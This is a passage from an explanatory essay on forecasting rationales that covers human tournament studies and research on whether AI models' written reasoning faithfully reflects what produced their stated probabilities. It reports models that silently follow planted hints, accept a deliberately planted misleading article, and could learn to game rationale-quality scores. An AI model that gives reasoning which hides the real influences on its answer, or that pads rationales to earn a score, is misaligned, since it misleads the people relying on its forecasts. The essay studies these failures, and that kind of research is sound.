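Rounding 30.8% to 30% has almost no effect on the expected score, and it avoids implying that the estimate of Corvane's risk is accurate to a tenth of a point. But "about 30%" could mean anything from 29–31% to 20–40%. A commenter in the forum discussion *Confidence confusion* argues that writing 31.5% may mislead readers about the speaker's confidence, while writing 30% misleads them about the speaker's best estimate, and suggests "31.5% ± 2.5%" for technical readers. For Corvane the margin would have to be far wider, because the choice of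 reference class alone moved the estimate between 15% and 60%.

An adviser can give a range without making the advice less persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) compared numerical advice with and without a confidence interval in twelve studies with 17,615 participants. In all but one study, people were more likely to follow the advice when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

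However, a range is harder to interpret for a yes-or-no event. If a model predicts that Corvane will carry between 200,000 and 300,000 passengers, the airport can later check whether the total fell inside the range. If the model gives a 20–45% chance that Corvane will fail, neither Corvane's failure nor its survival will show whether the right probability was inside the range. A model can make such a range clearer by specifying what it refers to, as Lewis does when he gives a range for what he thinks a typical superforecaster would say.

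The range also leaves the airport without a clear answer, because 25% lies inside it. Friedman and colleagues point out that if every probability in a range is equally likely, the range implies the same expected value as its midpoint. The airport would then have to act as though the model had given 32.5%, which is no better supported than 31%. A point estimate given with its resilience avoids this problem, and the airport would also know what evidence to look for before deciding.

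OpenAI's 2025 guidance favors round numbers or ranges for uncertain quantities. The airport would therefore lose little accuracy if the model followed it and wrote "about 30%". The guidance would work poorly if a model followed it by rounding a risk of 0.1% up to 1%. Writing "about 1 in 1,000" would keep the size of the risk clear with only one significant digit.

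## What the rationales of accurate forecasters contain

A reader can check a base rate against records and a calculation by redoing it, but it is less obvious what to look for in the ordinary prose that makes up much of a forecast's explanation. Most of the evidence on this comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people explained their probabilities in writing and researchers later scored the forecasts.

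### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project won the 2011–2015 tournament against four other research teams. Its forecasters could answer a question at any time while it was open and change their forecasts as often as they liked.

The project was also a large experiment that randomly assigned 2,400 people to twelve conditions in the first year, according to *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* by Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues. Some people received training in probability or in thinking through scenarios, and others received none. Some worked alone, some worked in teams of 15 to 20, and some traded in a prediction market. From the second year, the best forecasters worked together in teams of superforecasters. Training and teamwork were both associated with greater accuracy. Superforecasters were the most accurate, though their advantage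 reflected both their own skill and the help of skilled teammates.

The project encouraged forecasters to explain their numbers but did not require it. They left 424,764 rationales, many of which contain no explanation. "Affirming prior forecast", apparently one of several stock phrases on a menu, appears more than 37,000 times. For *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), Karvetski, Huang and colleagues kept only the first rationale that each person wrote on a yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463, with a median length of 35 words. In one, written on 20 December 2013, a forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-nation talks with North Korea would resume before the new year. The forecaster's reasons were that time was running out, that the United States still wanted nuclear weapons on the agenda, and that Kim had not signaled he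 was willing to discuss them.

### Comparison classes

An earlier study by Karvetski, a version of which appeared in 2022, looked for a few habits in forecasters' rationales. One was the use of a comparison class, also called a reference class. In 2019, forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile that summer. One wrote about how Kim behaves when he feels ignored, which doesn't address how often such launches happen. Another began to address this by noting that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017.

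The researchers trained a program to recognize comparison classes from words such as "year", "last" and "average". In the Good Judgment data, its scores correlated at 0.32 with forecasters' accuracy over a year (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). A measure of how much the writer weighed conflicting considerations, marked by more uses of "however" than "moreover", correlated at 0.28.

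In the final year, forecasters could also tick a box if they had used a comparison class. Their ticks correlated only 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the program's scores that year, and the two measures often disagreed. The program was crude, but it measured what people had written. A language model that writes "based on historical base rates" without giving one is, like a forecaster ticking the box, claiming to have used a comparison class without showing it.

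### Sixty patterns in 55,463 rationales

Karvetski and colleagues described sixty patterns that might appear in a rationale, each in a sentence or two, and predicted whether each would go with better or worse forecasts. GPT-4o, a language model, then scored every rationale 0, 1 or 2 on each pattern, at a total cost of about $400. The researchers dropped ten patterns that almost never appeared and used a statistical model to combine the rest into one quality score, which they always tested on data they had not used to fit it.

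They measured the accuracy of both individual forecasts and forecasters. To score a forecast, they subtracted its Brier score from that of the local crowd, the median of the preceding eleven forecasts on the question. If the crowd was at 20%, a forecaster said 10% and the event didn't happen, the forecaster beat the crowd by 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. To score a forecaster, they averaged that person's standardized scores across all the questions they answered in a season.

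The quality score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters. For older methods, which mostly counted types of words, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.39.

A correlation of 0.19 is small, accounting for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, compared with about 26% for a correlation of 0.51. Luck explains much of the difference between the two. If 10% is exactly right in the example above, the event still happens one time in ten, and the forecaster then scores 0.17 worse than the crowd. On average the forecaster scores only 0.01 better, an advantage that a single outcome can easily hide. Averaging over a season removes much of the luck. People who keep their forecasts up to date also get better season scores, so part of the 0.51 may reflect diligence rather than reasoning.

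Here are some of the patterns that mattered most, with invented sentences about Corvane's chance of failing within a year.

| Pattern | Went with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number and text agree | Better forecasts | "Failure is a real risk, but survival is more likely: 31%." |
| Facts | Better forecasts | "Three of 20 loss-making airlines stopped flying within a year." |
| Attention to timing | Better forecasts | "The loan falls due in eight months, inside the period in question." |
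| Extreme confidence | Worse forecasts | "Corvane will not survive the year." |
| Simplification | Worse forecasts | "Airlines that lose money fail." |
| Inside view only | Worse forecasters | "The new chief executive is determined to keep flying." |

Agreement between number and text had the largest positive weight for both forecasts and forecasters. It requires that the outcome the text describes as most likely gets the highest probability, and that the uncertainty in the text matches the number. Readers can easily check this. A rationale that calls Corvane's failure "very unlikely" and then gives it a 31% probability is inconsistent, even if the reader can't tell whether the words or the number is wrong.

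More than 90% of the clearly significant correlations went in the direction the researchers had predicted. Contrary to prediction, forecasters who complained that a situation was too complex to predict were slightly more accurate than others. Calling an outcome inevitable or impossible also had a positive weight in the combined score, while extreme confidence had a negative one, even though the two descriptions overlap heavily. The weight of any single pattern depends on which similar patterns are in the formula, so it needs careful interpretation.

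Many of these patterns are also less reliable than their names make them sound. When GPT-4o scored all sixty patterns together, it found that the number and text agreed in nearly every rationale. When the researchers asked about one pattern at a time, it gave 497 of 500 rationales the top score for disagreement between the two. The full list seems to help the model tell related patterns apart, so anyone who builds a simple checker for whether the text matches the number should test it first.

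A more worrying possibility is that GPT-4o's training data, which ran to October 2023, long after the tournament, may have included the outcomes. GPT-4o might then have found "simplification" in a rationale partly because the forecast had turned out wrong. The researchers tested this by applying the same formula to 42,809 rationales from a newer experiment, Team Dynamics, whose questions closed in summer 2025. The correlations were 0.16 for forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, and memorized outcomes can't explain them because the questions closed after the training data ended.

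The scores were much better for identifying bad forecasts than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the rationales into nine equal groups by quality score. The table shows how much accuracy rose from the lowest to the highest group within each third.

| | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts (Brier points against the crowd) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
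| Forecasters (standard deviations) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

A bank with thirty analysts' forecasts about X could therefore use the scores to decide which few to distrust, but the scores would be little help in choosing among the rest. Even discarding the worst forecasts may not change much if the bank uses the median, because a few bad forecasts hardly move it.

### What human readers reward

In the tournament's last season, the project showed selected rationales to other forecasters, who rated their usefulness from 1 to 5 based on how well the rationales applied the project's training. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with GPT-4o's scores on 5,190 rationales. They also compared GPT-4o's scores with helpfulness ratings from the Team Dynamics experiment.

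| Correlation with accuracy | Score from GPT-4o's patterns | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment, single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Good Judgment, forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Team Dynamics, single forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Team Dynamics, forecasters | 0.46 | 0.33 |

In the Good Judgment sample, human raters tended to give longer rationales higher ratings. The correlation between ratings and the square root of the word count was 0.62, while the correlation between length and forecast accuracy was −0.03. Raters did notice many of the right things, such as facts, which they liked, and gut feeling, which they disliked. But they gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign when the researchers considered all the patterns together. Raters also often disagreed with one another.

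People who wrote longer rationales on average were somewhat more accurate over a season, with a correlation of 0.24. This may be because people who take forecasting seriously both write more and forecast better. The correlation doesn't help a reader decide whether to believe the probability given with a single long rationale.

The first two rows of the table are unfair to the human raters. GPT-4o saw each forecaster's probability, but the raters saw only the text, so they could not have noticed when a number and its explanation disagreed. The researchers also fitted the formula to accuracy but asked the raters about usefulness. In the Team Dynamics experiment, the human ratings did slightly better on single forecasts. These results don't show that people can't judge rationales, but the raters preferred longer ones in both experiments.

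### Whether giving reasons helps

Accurate forecasters might write good rationales because they already think well, in which case making other people write the same way would do little for their accuracy. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to training, which allows a partial test. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 new forecasters who had received probability training with 199 who had not. The trained group wrote longer rationales with more facts and more statistical reasoning, as the course had taught them, but their accuracy was almost identical to the untrained group's.

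The sample is fairly small, and earlier analyses of the project found that training did improve accuracy. Still, the comparison shows that people can learn to write more like good forecasters without forecasting measurably better.

Psychologists have also directly tested the effect of giving reasons. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants chose an answer and gave a probability that it was right. People are usually overconfident on this task. In earlier studies, only about 75% of the answers to which they gave a 90% probability were correct.

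In the first experiment, participants answered ten questions normally. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. They were much better calibrated on the second set, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they rated 90% or higher.

In the second experiment, two hundred people chose their answers and then wrote either the best reason supporting their choice, the best reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason against the choice improved calibration, while writing a supporting reason had no effect. Writing one of each produced a slight improvement that was not statistically significant.

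Koriat and colleagues suggest that people think of supporting reasons anyway, so writing one down adds nothing. Opposing reasons are harder to produce. Eleven of the 66 people asked for opposing reasons wrote only or mostly supporting ones. In the group that wrote one of each, the opposing reason often only qualified the supporting one, which may be why it helped so little.

If this carries over to forecasting, writing a rationale for Corvane's 31% that lists only the losses, the loan and the late payments probably did little to improve the number. The airport should want the best argument that 31% is too high, for example that lenders often extend loans to airlines in trouble because they recover so little from a bankruptcy. The rationale should make that argument separately, because "although the lender might be patient, the losses are severe" only restates the case for failure.

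Giving reasons can even make a judgment worse. Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler argues that this happens because they temporarily assume it is true and then consider how well it would account for the evidence. Someone who has just written a paragraph about how Corvane could collapse would therefore tend to give collapse a higher probability than someone who has written about how it could survive.

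Koriat's participants had already chosen an answer, so they were probably treating it as true before they wrote a supporting reason. On Koehler's account, writing the reason would then have little further effect, which may explain the seemingly conflicting finding that it made no difference. The account also suggests that forecasters could, as a simple precaution, explain both outcomes before choosing a number.

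### Rewarding the explanation or the result

Employers and regulators often judge experts by their explanations because results take too long to arrive. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared judging forecasters by their results with judging them by their process. In the last year of the Good Judgment tournament, they trained 1,850 forecasters and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first was judged on its results, using Brier scores. The second was judged on its process, with half of the score based on other forecasters' ratings of its rationales and half on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and including links. The third was judged equally on both.

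The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The group judged on results scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the group judged on process 0.33. The gap between the results and process groups grew over the season. Differences between individual forecasters were smaller, and one of the two measures of accuracy showed no clear overall difference.

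Judging people on their explanations made them more persuasive but did not make their own forecasts more accurate. Readers changed their forecasts after 10.6% of their encounters with rationales from this process group, compared with 8.2% for the group judged on results. These changes usually made readers' forecasts more accurate, and the average improvement was the same whichever group had written the rationale.

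The process group may have done worse partly because it received less detailed feedback during the season. Its members learned how questions turned out but did not receive detailed Brier scores until the season ended, while the other two groups received theirs regularly. A different checklist might also have worked better. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found more generally that holding people accountable often did not help on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made judgments worse.

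The group judged on both process and results forecast nearly as accurately as the group judged only on results, and its rationales were nearly as persuasive as those of the group judged only on process. An organization that needs explanations can therefore ask for them without losing much accuracy, provided it also scores the forecasts.

### Rationales written by AI

All the correlations so far come from text that people wrote. A person who mentions the deadline has probably thought about it, and one who writes "I just feel it won't happen" has probably not looked anything up. A language model can add a deadline, a base rate and a "however" with no extra effort. It can write like a careful forecaster without having reasoned like one, much as the trained volunteers wrote better rationales without forecasting any better.

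A quality score could lose most of its value when applied to an AI's rationales. In the human data, the score worked mainly by identifying the worst rationales, and current models seldom write anything so careless. Training a model to earn high scores would make the problem worse, because the model could learn to include the patterns that the score rewards whatever its forecast. Training on readers' ratings would carry a similar risk and might also produce longer rationales.

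*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) applied such scoring to AI forecasts, using a language model to grade other models' rationales on five criteria: choice of sources, extraction of evidence, synthesis, agreement between reasoning and prediction, and recognition of uncertainty. Human raters used the same rubric. GPT-5 scored 0.95 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on synthesis and 0.30 higher on agreement between reasoning and prediction, while the two were level on extracting evidence. The paper links these gaps to GPT-5's better forecasts.

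Agreement between the reasoning and the stated probability again appears to be a useful sign of accuracy. But a more capable model is likely to write better rationales and also forecast better, just as a more diligent person is, so the comparison doesn't show whether a reader could use the rationales to tell GPT-5's good forecasts from its bad ones, which is what someone who already uses GPT-5 would need to do.

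*WorldReasoner* (2026) comes closer to that question by comparing correct and incorrect forecasts on how well the AI forecasters recall key events and how precise their sources are. The researchers treat the model-by-model comparisons as exploratory because few forecasts remained, especially for the newest models, after they filtered out questions that the models' training data might have contaminated.

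A stronger test would score the rationales for several thousand forecasts by one model, on questions that closed after its training, for the sixty patterns and check whether the low-scoring forecasts were less accurate. It should also compare how well the scores and the stated probabilities alone predict accuracy, because GPT-4o saw the probability when it graded the human rationales, and a forecast of 99% on a doubtful question is suspicious whatever its rationale.

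## Whether the written reasoning produced the number

Suppose a model gives Corvane Air a 31% chance of failing and mentions the airline's late payments to its fuel supplier. The late payments may have raised the number. But if the prompt also contained the bank analyst's forecast of 35%, the model may have stayed close to that figure and then written a paragraph to justify its estimate. Reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer.

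In the invented forecast about X, the model wrote "3%" before its reasons, so those reasons cannot have affected the number. At best, they describe what did. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, can affect the number but doesn't have to. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between evidence that affects the answer through the written reasoning and evidence that affects it directly.

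A model can write out correct steps without using them to reach its answer, and the text may not reveal this. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small models on sums such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. (The numbers wrap around at 97, so −1 becomes 96.) A model could get the 96 by working out 18 − 19, or by solving the whole sum from the prompt and ignoring its own middle step. Changing the 18 to 40 shows which, because a model that uses its written step will answer 21, while one that skips it will still answer 96. The models learned to use the middle step when the training examples contained few errors in it, and to skip it once the errors passed a certain level.

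### Changing the evidence

The same method works on the evidence in a prompt. The airport could delete the fuel supplier's court claim, ask for the forecast again, and compare the new number and reasoning with the originals.

| Number | Reasoning text | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Changes to match | The text reflects evidence that mattered |
| Moves | Stays the same | The claim affected the number without the text showing it |
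| Stays the same | Changes to match | The model cited the claim, but it did not affect the number |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The claim affected neither |

Even the top row is not proof of faithfulness, since the deleted claim could have changed the number and the text separately.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to a model's own report of which facts mattered. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a manager will hire a punctual white man over a more experienced Black woman who arrived five minutes late. Replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" leaves the prediction unchanged, so his identity had no measurable influence. Removing the punctuality requirement reverses the prediction. The paper defines a fact's influence as the share of replacements that change the answer. With only three replacements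 and a true influence of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 29 percentage points.

They also show that the choice of which facts to check matters. If an auditor checks only the facts a model labels as important, the model can get its best audit score by labeling none. The auditor should therefore also check some facts chosen without regard to the model's report. In the evidence trail for Corvane, the model listed the analyst's 35% as "not used". The airport should delete that forecast too and see whether the 31% changes.

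Such tests need many repetitions, because a model's answers vary even when the evidence stays the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also give the same answer after the evidence is removed because it learned about the subject in training.

### Hints that models do not mention

Much of the early evidence came from adding hints to questions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that hints such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert swayed models' choices without appearing in their chains of thought. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%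 of the time. The chains of thought that didn't acknowledge the hint were longer than those that did, so length isn't evidence that a chain of thought is faithful.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their answers to the user. Someone who reads only the final rationale may therefore miss an influence recorded in the thinking text. The exact rates depend on the grading method, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

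A model that leaves out an influence may also have given an incomplete account rather than a false one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, told small models that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. Models that switched to it failed to mention the professor at least 80% of the time. But when the researchers drew 16 such answers from Gemma-3-4B, at least one mentioned the professor in nearly 90% of cases. Drawing more answers made little difference when the hint was in the question's formatting. The researchers also found that an unmentioned hint could change the answer through the chain of thought, presumably by affecting which arguments the model wrote down.

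This is a fair defense of the chain of thought, but it doesn't help the airport much. The airport sees one answer, and it would want to know if the analyst's 35% had biased the whole argument.

More encouraging results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

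gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider could not have supplied.

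However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Every question had only two possible answers, so the study doesn't show whether a rationale for 31% would help anyone predict a fall to 20%.

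### Removing articles from a forecaster's prompt

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning was faithful to the probability it stated. They had Eternis-Forecaster 8B answer 354 questions with news articles attached, then removed one article at a time, which made 1,303 comparisons. For each version of a prompt, they averaged the stated probability over three answers. Removing an article moved the average by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those, or 23%, the reasoning text changed no more than it would from asking the original question again. Across all comparisons, the sizes of the changes in the probability and in the text had a correlation of only 0.22.

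The researchers measured changes in the text by counting shared words and matching sequences of characters. This method can miss an important change, since replacing "will" with "won't" reverses a conclusion but changes few characters. It can also register a large change when a model has only reworded the same argument.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes a case in which a model gave similar rationales for different answers. A document given to Claude Sonnet 4.6 falsely described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. The model partly accepted this under one instruction and rejected it under another. Both times it listed the same three facts about him and rated its confidence 4 out of 5. The two rationales scored 0.92 for similarity, although one ended by allowing that there might be another Tsutomu Seki and the other by noting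 a conflict with what the model knew. Across eight models, rationales had an average similarity of 0.78 in the 71 pairs with opposite answers, compared with 0.82 in pairs with the same answer. The facts in a rationale may therefore be a poor guide to which way a model will decide.

Chance could account for some of the 460 shifts that Sarfati and colleagues counted. If a model's stated probability has a standard deviation of ten points from one answer to the next, two averages of three answers will differ by more than five points about half the time, even with identical prompts. The written reasoning would have had no real change to reflect in shifts that were due to chance. Many of the questions were open-ended, so the count could also be too low. A model that switched from one answer at 40% to a different answer at 40% would appear not to have shifted.

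The researchers then added evidence instead of removing it. Claude Sonnet wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions, and the researchers inserted it among the real ones. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it in 81.2% of cases, and mentioned the article but resisted it in 14.7%. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it in only 12 cases (2.5%). That rate is much better than the one for removed articles, though the two aren't directly comparable, because a language model judged whether the text mentioned the planted article.

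The model's openness about its reasoning was useful because a reader could have seen the false article there and objected. It did not make the forecasts more accurate, because the model treated almost any plausible article as strong evidence, and describing a bad method faithfully does not improve the number it produces.

Sarfati and colleagues also checked whether the estimates from their internal probes shifted with the stated probabilities. Across all the removed and planted articles, changes in a probe's estimate of whether the answer was right correlated at 0.57 with changes in the stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 cases where the text stayed the same, they still moved in the same direction 79% of the time.

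The gap between 0.57 and 0.22 is striking, but the comparison slightly disadvantages the text. The probe's estimate is a probability, whereas the text had to be scored with a crude measure of similarity, and the 0.22 covers only the removed articles. A probe also can't replace a rationale. It might show the airport that something had changed the model's assessment of Corvane, but not that the cause was a loan or a late payment.

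### Forecasts without reasoning

In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues had a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer with and without its chain of thought. To prevent reasoning, they inserted an empty reasoning section after the prompt, so the model went straight to its answer. They drew ten answers to each question in each condition.

The average confidence for each question was nearly the same with or without reasoning, with a correlation of 0.90 on the main test set and 0.87 and 0.78 on two sets of questions from a different source. On the main set, the answer given without reasoning matched the model's usual reasoned answer on 67% of questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

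So the model reached roughly the same confidence without writing out its reasoning. That doesn't prove the reasoning had no effect when the model did write it. A person might guess that Corvane's risk is 31%, then work through the records and get 31% again, and the second figure would still come from the records. To find out whether the reasoning had an effect, researchers would have to alter it partway through, as Wang and colleagues did with their sums, and see whether the stated probability changed with it.

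Both Eternis models are fairly small and were specially trained in forecasting, so larger general models may behave differently. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. On questions that mainly required recall, a probe could often identify the final answer near the start of the reasoning, well before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions that needed several steps, the probe and the text tended to progress toward the answer together. On a measure of how differently the two progressed, where 0 means in step, the result for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.42 on the recall questions and 0.01 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.44 and 0.23.

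*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar finding from earlier research, that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. The coin-toss experiments fit this pattern. The models' estimates nearly always followed their written counts, even when the counts were wrong, which is good evidence that the reasoning produced the numbers. A model that works through Corvane's base rate and likelihood ratio may well depend on its written steps in the same way, while a model that weighs a few facts about X could more easily reach 3% without writing out its reasoning.

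Reasoning can also affect a number through its tone. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding or suppressing confidence-related phrases in the chain of thought changed a model's confidence, and that differences in length did not explain the effect. A model that wrote "clearly" twice might rate its answer 95% instead of 85% with the same argument, in which case the text would have helped produce the number without giving a reason for it.

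### Where stated confidence comes from

A model that gives nearly the same confidence without written reasoning must get it from somewhere else. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced the source of confidence ratings inside Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, and then a request to rate its confidence. The model might have worked out a rating only when it reached the request, or it might have formed an assessment while processing the answer and retrieved it later.

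The researchers focused on the line break immediately after the answer. A model of this kind cannot look ahead, so at that point it has no information that anyone will ask for a rating. When they pushed the activations there towards high or low confidence, the later rating moved in the same direction. They also copied the activations at the line break from a question on which the model had been unsure into one on which it had been confident. Its confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying from another question on which it had been confident did not have this effect.

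In a further test, the researchers blocked the model's access to the question and answer while it produced the rating. The rating changed in about 10% of trials, no more than in a control condition. When they blocked access to the line break instead, the rating changed in up to 21% of trials. This fits the retrieval explanation, but the effect was modest, which suggests that the model can also produce ratings in other ways.

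The stored assessment also reflected more than how readily the model had produced the words of its answer. Activations at the line break accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while a combination of six measures based on token probabilities accounted for 10%. The stated number is therefore a self-assessment, at least in the sense that it comes from an evaluation of the answer and isn't invented on request.

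A real self-assessment can still be wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes the state that follows an answer as "imperfectly truth-anchored". That state predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer or decline to commit.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found a small group of components in two 3-billion-parameter models that raised stated confidence when the answer was wrong. Adjusting those components reduced the calibration error on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. The drop to 0.02 overstates the second model's improvement. A gentler adjustment left that model with a higher calibration error, 0.06, but a better (lower) Brier score, so the stronger adjustment probably reduced its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If such components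 help raise a stated probability from 80% to 95%, a rationale that lists only facts about the question omits part of the cause.

The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues also don't show that a model could explain its rating accurately, because they measured only ratings. The assessment at the line break might combine many features of the question and answer without recording what each contributed. If someone then asked "Why 90%?", the model would have to write new text, and it could compose plausible reasons from the question and answer, as an outsider could. The bank teller who is 95% sure that a note is fake may have the same problem. The teller's confidence comes from a real judgment, but a teller asked for a reason may say "the paper feels wrong" when really reacting to the color. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process they found counts as introspection in any stronger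 sense.

The main experiments also had reasoning switched off. The researchers found a similar pattern in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, but its information about confidence was also spread through the chain of thought. All the ratings concerned an answer the model had already given. In "3% chance that X goes bankrupt", the probability is itself the answer, so the model may arrive at it differently.

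### Sound arguments that did not cause the number

One could reply that the cause of a number doesn't matter if the argument for it is good. Mathematicians often guess a theorem before they can prove it, and nobody rejects the proof for that reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of how the model reasoned. But they warn that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Both positions are reasonable because they suit different kinds of explanation.

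For Corvane, the argument is enough if the airport can check it. The airport can look up the airlines in the register and redo the calculation. If the steps are correct, they support 31% even if the model got its figure by lowering the analyst's 35%. The model would then resemble Halim, who had good evidence for a sunny day but didn't base his confidence on it. The airport's confidence would still be based on the records.

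The cause of the number can still matter to the airport if the analyst's forecast led the model to choose loss-making airlines as its class. Using all regional airlines would have given a much lower figure. Every step in the calculation would be correct, and the bias would lie entirely in the choice of class, which is another reason for the model to list the classes it rejected.

With the forecast for X, by contrast, the bank can confirm every fact in the rationale, including that X's owner can put in more money, and still not have checked the number. The number depends on the model's judgment of how much those facts matter, and the rationale explains that judgment only if it accurately describes how the model reached the number.

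Suppose the owner then announces that X will get no more money. The bank should raise the figure, perhaps by a lot, if the model's 3% depended on that help, but much less correction is needed if it didn't. An unfaithful rationale would lead the bank to make the wrong adjustment even if the original 3% was well calibrated.

The bank also cannot assume that an accurate model gives faithful explanations. *RFEval* (2026) covers twelve open models and classifies 49.7% of their outputs as unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning was inconsistent with the answer. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, it found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between accuracy and faithfulness. Faithfulness may be even lower on difficult questions, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that answers generated with greater uncertainty tend to be less faithful.

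The reader's expertise also matters, because an argument offers little protection against error if nobody reading it can check it, however sound it looks. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a doctor may spot an error in a medical explanation that a patient finds convincing, and they cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

If the bank can't verify how the reasons lead to 3%, it can at least test whether they affect the forecast. It could add to the prompt that the owner will put in no more money, ask for the forecast twenty times, and compare the average with the average of twenty answers to the original prompt. If both are about 3%, the bank should disregard what the rationale says about the owner's money.

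## Whether asking for reasoning improves the numbers

If the bank finds that the reasons affect the forecast, it still has to find out whether they make the forecast more accurate. "Show your reasoning" can mean different requests. The bank could tell the model to think through X's prospects before giving a probability, or to follow a particular method, such as starting from a base rate. It could also ask the model to defend the 3% after giving it, but a defense can't improve the forecast unless the model is allowed to revise it.

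### Telling a model how to forecast

Schoenegger and colleagues compared a plain request for a probability with 37 others that added an instruction or changed the wording. They tried all 38 on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. They took each forecast's Brier score and subtracted the score the same model earned on the same question with the plain request, so negative numbers in the table are improvements.

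| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 13.4 points |
| Say how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases | −0.014 | 15.2 points |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 points |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 points |
| Use several reference classes | −0.004 | 13.9 points |
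| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 points |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 | 16.7 points |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and pick one | +0.033 | 17.5 points |

In the main analysis, only the two harmful instructions at the bottom had statistically significant effects. But the paper seems to have corrected its p-values for multiple comparisons twice. The effect of asking about 100 similar cases was 2.56 standard errors from zero, which gives p = 0.010 before correction. Correcting once for 37 comparisons raises this to 0.128, but the paper lists 0.128 as the uncorrected value and 0.774 as the corrected one. The effect isn't significant after one correction or two, but the evidence for it is stronger than 0.774 suggests.

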